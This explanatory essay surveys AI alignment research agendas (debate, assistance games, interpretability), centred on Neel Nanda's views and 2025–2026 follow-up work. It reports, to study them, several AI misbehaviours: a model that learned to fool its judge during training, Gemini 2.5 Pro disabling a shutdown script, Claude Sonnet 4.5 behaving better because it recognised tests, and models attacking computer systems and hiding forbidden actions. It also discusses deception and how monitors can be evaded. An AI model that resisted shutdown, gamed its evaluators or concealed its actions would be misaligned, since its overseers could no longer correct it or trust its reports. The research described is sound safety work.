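The saving grows when each paper's claim rests on further claims of the same kind. With three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie. Running 300 debates would expose it about 99% of the time, whereas checking everything would mean examining 970,299 claims. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. This holds for every question, while the 2025 guarantee holds only on average. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. This kind of black box always answers simple questions correctly, but people sometimes get them wrong.

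### Experiments with debate

People can learn from AI debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single AI adviser, who might be arguing for either answer, left accuracy about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

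Nanda's worry about rhetoric was justified too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. When one side used tricks such as jargon, fallacies or extra length, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards it, averaged over cases where it was right and cases where it was wrong. They kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt might have a smaller effect.

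*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the AI judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was both better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and had its claims checked by the judge. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement.

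These experiments used debate to judge answers, but Irving proposed it as a way to train AI. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a model on maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge and its verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% with direct rewards for correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer with a critic. That may matter more than the extra two points, because developers who can't measure accuracy don't know when to stop training.

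In early runs, the critic also wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limiting it to 150 words fixed this but left it less room to explain real mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives another reason for caution by proving that small errors in the judge's feedback can do disproportionate damage to what the debaters learn. Debate now has much better support than when Nanda wrote about it, but most of the successful training so far has been on problems whose answers researchers could check.

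### Assistance games

Stuart Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and a machine pursues it. As with power-seeking AI, a machine whose objective is wrong still has a reason to stay switched on. "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," as Russell puts it. The draft lists his three principles for a different kind of machine:

1. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences.
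2. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

An assistance game puts these principles into mathematical form. A person and a machine share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. One version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone and works out what they are trying to achieve. In the cooperative version, the person also tries to help the machine understand, for example by correcting its mistakes.

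*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, shows why uncertainty could make a machine accept being switched off. Suppose a machine thinks there is a 60% chance that an action is worth +10 to its user and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or let the user decide. Assume the user knows which is true and stops the action if it is harmful.

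| Choice | If the action is good (60%) | If it is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the user decide | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Letting the user decide is best when the machine is unsure whether an action is good and the user will decide correctly. But if the machine is certain that the action is worth +10, acting and asking are both worth +10, so it gains nothing by asking. If the user also makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, asking is worth only +8, and the machine does better by ignoring them. The incentive to defer shrinks as the machine becomes surer of what people want, which is dangerous if the machine is wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the machine's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

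Learning preferences from behaviour is also hard. Someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win but played badly, or may have lost on purpose, and the moves alone don't show which. Stuart Armstrong argues that because people are irrational, their behaviour fits many different sets of values, and that choosing the simplest set doesn't solve the problem. Nanda considered this an important area for future work. He also thought that assistance games mostly addressed outer alignment, so even a good solution could leave inner misalignment unsolved.

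He gave no overall verdict on whether the agenda would work, but noted that far more effort was going into the standard model. Assistance games were also very hard to compute. Earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals, but Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, handled more than 10⁴⁰⁰ in a game based on Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. Their system predicts the finished house and the person's next moves, then uses these predictions to plan its own moves.

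When working with a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player removed a misplaced block, the assistant often removed similar ones. But each player had an exact blueprint to follow, so the experiment largely avoided Armstrong's problem. Laidlaw and colleagues did not apply the method to language models, but left that for future work.

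Two papers from July 2026 show how much of the computational difficulty remains. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an exact solution to the game for cases where the machine can resolve its uncertainty in a single step, but planning for the general case is still too slow to do while the machine is running. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient methods for a person and a machine who interact repeatedly. With these methods, the pair earns in the long run at least about 63% of what the best joint strategy would have earned, and no efficient method can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

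## Research under uncertainty and the beliefs that guide it

Researchers who trust no particular plan or threat model can instead do robustly good work. In the draft, Nanda bases the case for such work on a deliberately vague worry that humanity could end up in the position of gorillas if it creates a more intelligent species. People bear gorillas no ill will, but gorillas survive today only because people want them to. This worry is a reason to care about AGI, but it doesn't favour any particular research. Nanda concluded that researchers should still pick specific problems, favouring those that matter on many paths to AGI.

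In the published summary, Nanda contrasts two styles of reasoning, using terms from a 2014 essay on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Sequence thinking follows one chain of argument, so a single wrong step can undermine the conclusion. Cluster thinking weighs many rough arguments that support the same conclusion. For example, if five independent arguments favor a line of research and each has a 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

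Arguments for a line of research are rarely independent. Nanda notes that interpretability research often depends on the assumption that people can understand a neural network at all, and if they can't, most of the arguments for it fail together. Nanda also warns that the label is only a rough heuristic, and that research with good arguments for it might still do more harm than good. For example, a better understanding of networks could help companies build more capable ones sooner.

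Robustness research deals with failures on unfamiliar data. For example, someone can change a picture of a panda in ways no person would notice and cause an image network to label it a gibbon with high confidence. Nanda saw many misalignment worries as concerns about accidents of this general kind, where a system does well in training but badly in the real world. His examples include a self-driving car that can't cope with snow in Texas and an AI that behaves well only until it escapes its trainers' control.

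Forecasters try to predict when AGI will arrive and which methods will lead to it. Nanda was most excited about scaling laws, which describe how a language model's error falls as developers add data, computing power and parameters. The error follows a power law, so each tenfold increase cuts it by the same proportion (about 11% if the exponent is 0.05). GPT-3 confirmed the scaling laws' earlier predictions. Better forecasts could change people's plans, since spending ten years becoming a professor makes more sense if AGI is far away.

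### Deconfusion and field-building

People who favour deconfusion think much of this work is premature. The draft borrows MIRI's comparison of aligning current systems to launching a rocket to the moon without knowing Newtonian mechanics. Nanda at first found deconfusion strange because it seemed absurdly ambitious and gave researchers little feedback on their progress.

Successful examples of deconfusion changed his mind. Mathematicians had turned vague ideas about uncertainty, symmetry and conflict into probability theory, group theory and game theory. Within alignment, he admired Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski's work on embedded agency. Standard theories treat an agent as separate from its environment. This fits the Go program AlphaGo, which has no notion of itself, but an AGI would be part of the world it reasons about and could modify itself or tamper with its own reward. These examples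 show that deconfusion can work, but they give little evidence of how often it fails, because people don't remember the failures.

Nanda's case for field-building is that a researcher who brings one equally capable person into the field may do as much good as in a whole career of research, though he added that it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. The argument is strongest if AGI is far away, since newcomers will then have time to learn.

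Technical work can also build the field. Alignment had long seemed "overly weird and sci-fi-ish" to academics, and good papers at major conferences helped make it respectable. Nanda thought a large part of the benefit of alignment research so far had come from field-building, and that a shortage of mentors was holding newcomers back. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch he joined, has since grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025.

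### The case for interpretability

Interpretability was Nanda's clearest example of robustly good work, and in the published summary he declared his new job at Anthropic as a conflict of interest. His focus was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network's parameters produce its behaviour. Researchers had, for example, extracted the algorithm that an image network uses to detect curves. He gave four reasons for caring about it:

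- *Inner alignment.* If many sets of parameters do equally well in training, people can only notice the subtler differences by looking inside.
- *Cooperation.* Groups with different powerful AIs may find it easier to cooperate if they understand the systems better.
- *A last check.* Developers might detect misalignment before they deploy a dangerous system.
- *Real examples.* Researchers could study misaligned systems in detail and use what they learn to align them.

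In 2022, Nanda expanded these into 19 arguments in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which took him between one and three hours to write. The new arguments included helping regulators audit models, training AIs to interpret other AIs, and "microscope AI", where people learn how a network solves a problem and then do the job themselves instead of deploying an AI agent. A small discussion group rated the arguments out of ten. Speeding up other alignment research came first, followed by checking models for deception. Cooperation, one of Nanda's original four arguments, came last. He warned readers not to take these quick ratings seriously.

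The group disagreed most about when to use the tools. Nanda preferred to audit a model after training, because a model gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts, so even a skilled deceiver might not know how to hide them. If aliens were reading his mind, he said, he'd have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts that their tools would miss. He feared that using the tools during training would break them, because training would favour models that fooled them. Others thought that early use could steer training away from deceptive models. Training might have to produce a crude deceiver, which couldn't fool the tools, before it produced a sophisticated one that might.

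In August 2023, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* rejected most of the list. One of its main objections is that other methods can probably achieve the goals of interpretability better, especially counteracting deception. Nanda replied in a later review of his own post that he largely agreed with responses by Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. He still thought interpretability could help in many ways, which was his main point, and he preferred having many reasons in mind to planning backwards from one "specific and fragile theory of change".

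This is cluster thinking again, and it doesn't fully answer the objection, because some other method could be better for every use on the list, however long it is. Finding out requires comparing the methods on particular tasks, which Nanda's team later began to do.

### How Nanda changed his mind

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. A deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal reasoning seems much harder. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that looking inside models might let people systematically block all jailbreaks, the tricks users use to get around a model's restrictions.

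Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, rejected both of his former beliefs. Current tools miss things, and researchers have no correct answer to check their explanations against. To rule out deception, they would also have to show that they hadn't overlooked it. Nanda didn't know whether that meant understanding 90% of a network or 99.99%. He was just as pessimistic about tests of behaviour alone, and doubted that any current approach would produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence. He had some hope that earlier AI systems might do the research needed to find better approaches.

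He therefore recommended combining several imperfect methods. Suppose one monitor misses 20% of dangerous actions and another misses 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 6%. If they tend to miss the same actions, the second adds much less, so a mediocre method that fails in different ways can be more useful than a better one that fails in the same way. In his interview with 80,000 Hours that July, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers used to detect signs of behavior such as deception in a model's internal activity.

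In December 2025, Nanda, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy and others at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for making AGI go well and measure progress on "proxy tasks", which are tests it can run on current models. As with any proxy, a method can do well on the test without solving the real problem. For example, a lie detector that catches only open admissions could score perfectly and still miss strategic deception.

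The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activity as a combination of features that people can hopefully recognise. It had measured how accurately they reproduced the original activity, but found it hard to say how much a better score mattered. Practical tests were more informative. The researchers expected classifiers built from these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders were still useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

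Two of the team's examples are relevant to the 2023 critique. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt said that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so the researchers did not need to look inside the network.

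The other example supports interpretability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. Realistic tests might have worked too, but they are very hard to write when the model is checking whether it is being tested. The researchers needed only one pair of contrasting prompts to find the pattern, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

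*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the new approach "quietly broken" because it keeps the field's tools but judges them by a chosen downstream measure. Earlier researchers hoped that understanding networks would eventually prove useful in ways nobody could specify beforehand. A team that drops any project without a measurable result within weeks could miss such benefits. Nanda and his colleagues don't rule this out. They claim only that the next researcher to join the field will probably do more good by taking the pragmatic approach.

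### Anthropic's new priorities and a case for optimism

Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of networks and now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does some basic science. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Monitors already in use were based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though they weren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

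Lindsey also points out that models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, which complicates the advice from Nanda's team to try simple methods first. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading a model's reasoning solved the Gemini case, but it will work less well on models that write less of it down. This weakens the 2023 critique, because examining a model's internals becomes more valuable as the main alternative, reading its reasoning, gets worse.

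Other researchers now think the original ambition was abandoned too early. Much of the pessimism came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a network with more concepts than neurons has to store several concepts in the same neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one much-studied image network were easy to interpret, but ordinary improvements to the network's design raised the share to 99–100% without changing its size or training data.

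In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report similar results for language models. They looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron activates for both the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, which makes sense because it adds "John" to the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. These results make a full understanding of networks look more achievable than it did in 2025. Nanda's problem of proving that deception is absent remains, since many readable neurons could still produce deception together.

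### Four beliefs that drive the disagreements

Researchers who agree about the evidence on a method may still disagree about whether to work on it. Nanda traced many such disagreements to four key considerations, which are beliefs about AGI. He discussed them briefly in the published summary and in more detail in the draft. In the table, two hypothetical researchers, Ana and Ben, take opposite positions on all four.

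| Key consideration | Ana's answer and what it favours | Ben's answer and what it favours |
|---|---|---|
| *Timelines.* How long until AGI? | Under 10 years: practical work on today's most powerful systems | About 40 years: theory, deconfusion and field-building |
| *Resemblance.* Will AGI be a bigger and better version of current systems? | Yes: experiments on current systems | No, it needs fundamental new ideas: conceptual and robustly good work |
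| *Takeoff.* Will capabilities rise smoothly? | Yes: learning from early failures and using weaker AIs to help align stronger ones | No, they will jump: solving the problem before the jump |
| *Difficulty.* How hard is alignment? | AGI is fairly safe by default: engineering, and more attention to misuse | It will probably go wrong: slowing development and rethinking the approach |

The four answers can favor different approaches. For example, someone who expects AGI soon and thinks alignment is very hard would see little time to develop the theory that the problem seems to need. Slowing AI development would provide more time, which makes it more attractive to them.

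On timelines, the draft relies mainly on a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers will have enough computing power to train a model as capable as the human brain. The draft gives the report's median estimate as 30 years away, or roughly 2050, though Nanda thought the framework mattered more than the number. By December 2025, his team thought AGI within two to five years was likely enough to favour work that would produce results in that time, though it remained uncertain and didn't call this the most likely outcome. By the draft's reasoning, a substantial chance of AGI by 2030 is enough to weaken the case for slow conceptual work and for training people who will need years to become useful.

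The draft has a similar argument about whether AGI will resemble current systems. If it does, work done now is more useful and probably more urgent, so researchers should perhaps act as though it will, even if they think the chance is only 10%. They can change course later. Nanda noted the objection that field-building may need an early start and might be worth more if AGI takes longer. His team's later experience suggests another objection, that methods developed on early systems may not carry over even if AGI comes from the same line of research. Today's leading models are still neural networks, but most interpretability techniques struggle with long written reasoning and with models that act as agents.

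Under Paul Christiano's test, which the draft uses, takeoff is continuous if world GDP doubles in four years before it doubles in one. World GDP now doubles every 20 to 40 years, or grows about 2–3.5% a year. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one would take 100%. Neither has happened, so the test can't settle the question yet. It might never settle it, because a system could be dangerous before it has much effect on the economy.

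People who expect a jump often think an AGI could rapidly improve itself. They also point out that human intelligence appeared suddenly on an evolutionary timescale. The draft's counterargument is that evolution wasn't selecting for intelligence until fairly recently, while AI developers pursue it deliberately.

Ana's view does predict warning shots, which are serious failures by systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. Lindsey describes Claude and other AI systems attacking real people's computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, which looks much like what Ana would expect. A sudden jump could still come later, but developers have had some warning.

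Nanda found the difficulty of alignment the vaguest of the four and said he didn't understand it well. Even the optimists he had in mind, such as Christiano and Shah, thought there was something like a 90% chance that things go fine. MIRI was among the strongest proponents of the view that alignment is hard.

Recent evidence doesn't settle this either. Lindsey reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, which supports Ben. Cammarata's optimism supports Ana, at least about how well people can understand the systems they build. Nanda's view falls between theirs. He doubts that anyone will have reliable safeguards for superintelligence, but told 80,000 Hours that he didn't think the situation was "completely doomed". If people can be fairly sure that an early system isn't sabotaging them, that system may help them be surer about the next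 one.

### Choosing what to work on

When Nanda began the overview, he assumed that one perspective was correct and most other work was useless. In the draft's conclusion, he calls this "completely wrong". Most researchers he met thought most others were doing great work and wanted the field to pursue many approaches at once. He therefore advised people to choose work largely by comparative advantage, meaning what best suits their skills and interests, as long as it seems broadly reasonable.

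His team followed the same principle in 2025, when it applied its existing skill at working with the insides of models to different problems. This also shows the limit of the advice, because the team hadn't learned from its skills that its earlier projects were making slow progress.

Nanda also wanted researchers to form their own view of what could go wrong and why their work would help. Deferring to experts might give them a more accurate view, but he thought it was hard to do good research based on a view whose reasoning they didn't understand. Their first attempt would be wrong in important ways, but they could improve it by trying again.

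Nanda closes the draft with an exercise in which readers take a blank sheet of paper somewhere quiet and spend an hour writing, in as much detail as possible, how AI could lead to a catastrophe. They note which parts seem most speculative or confusing, then go back and look for as many flaws in the story as they can find.
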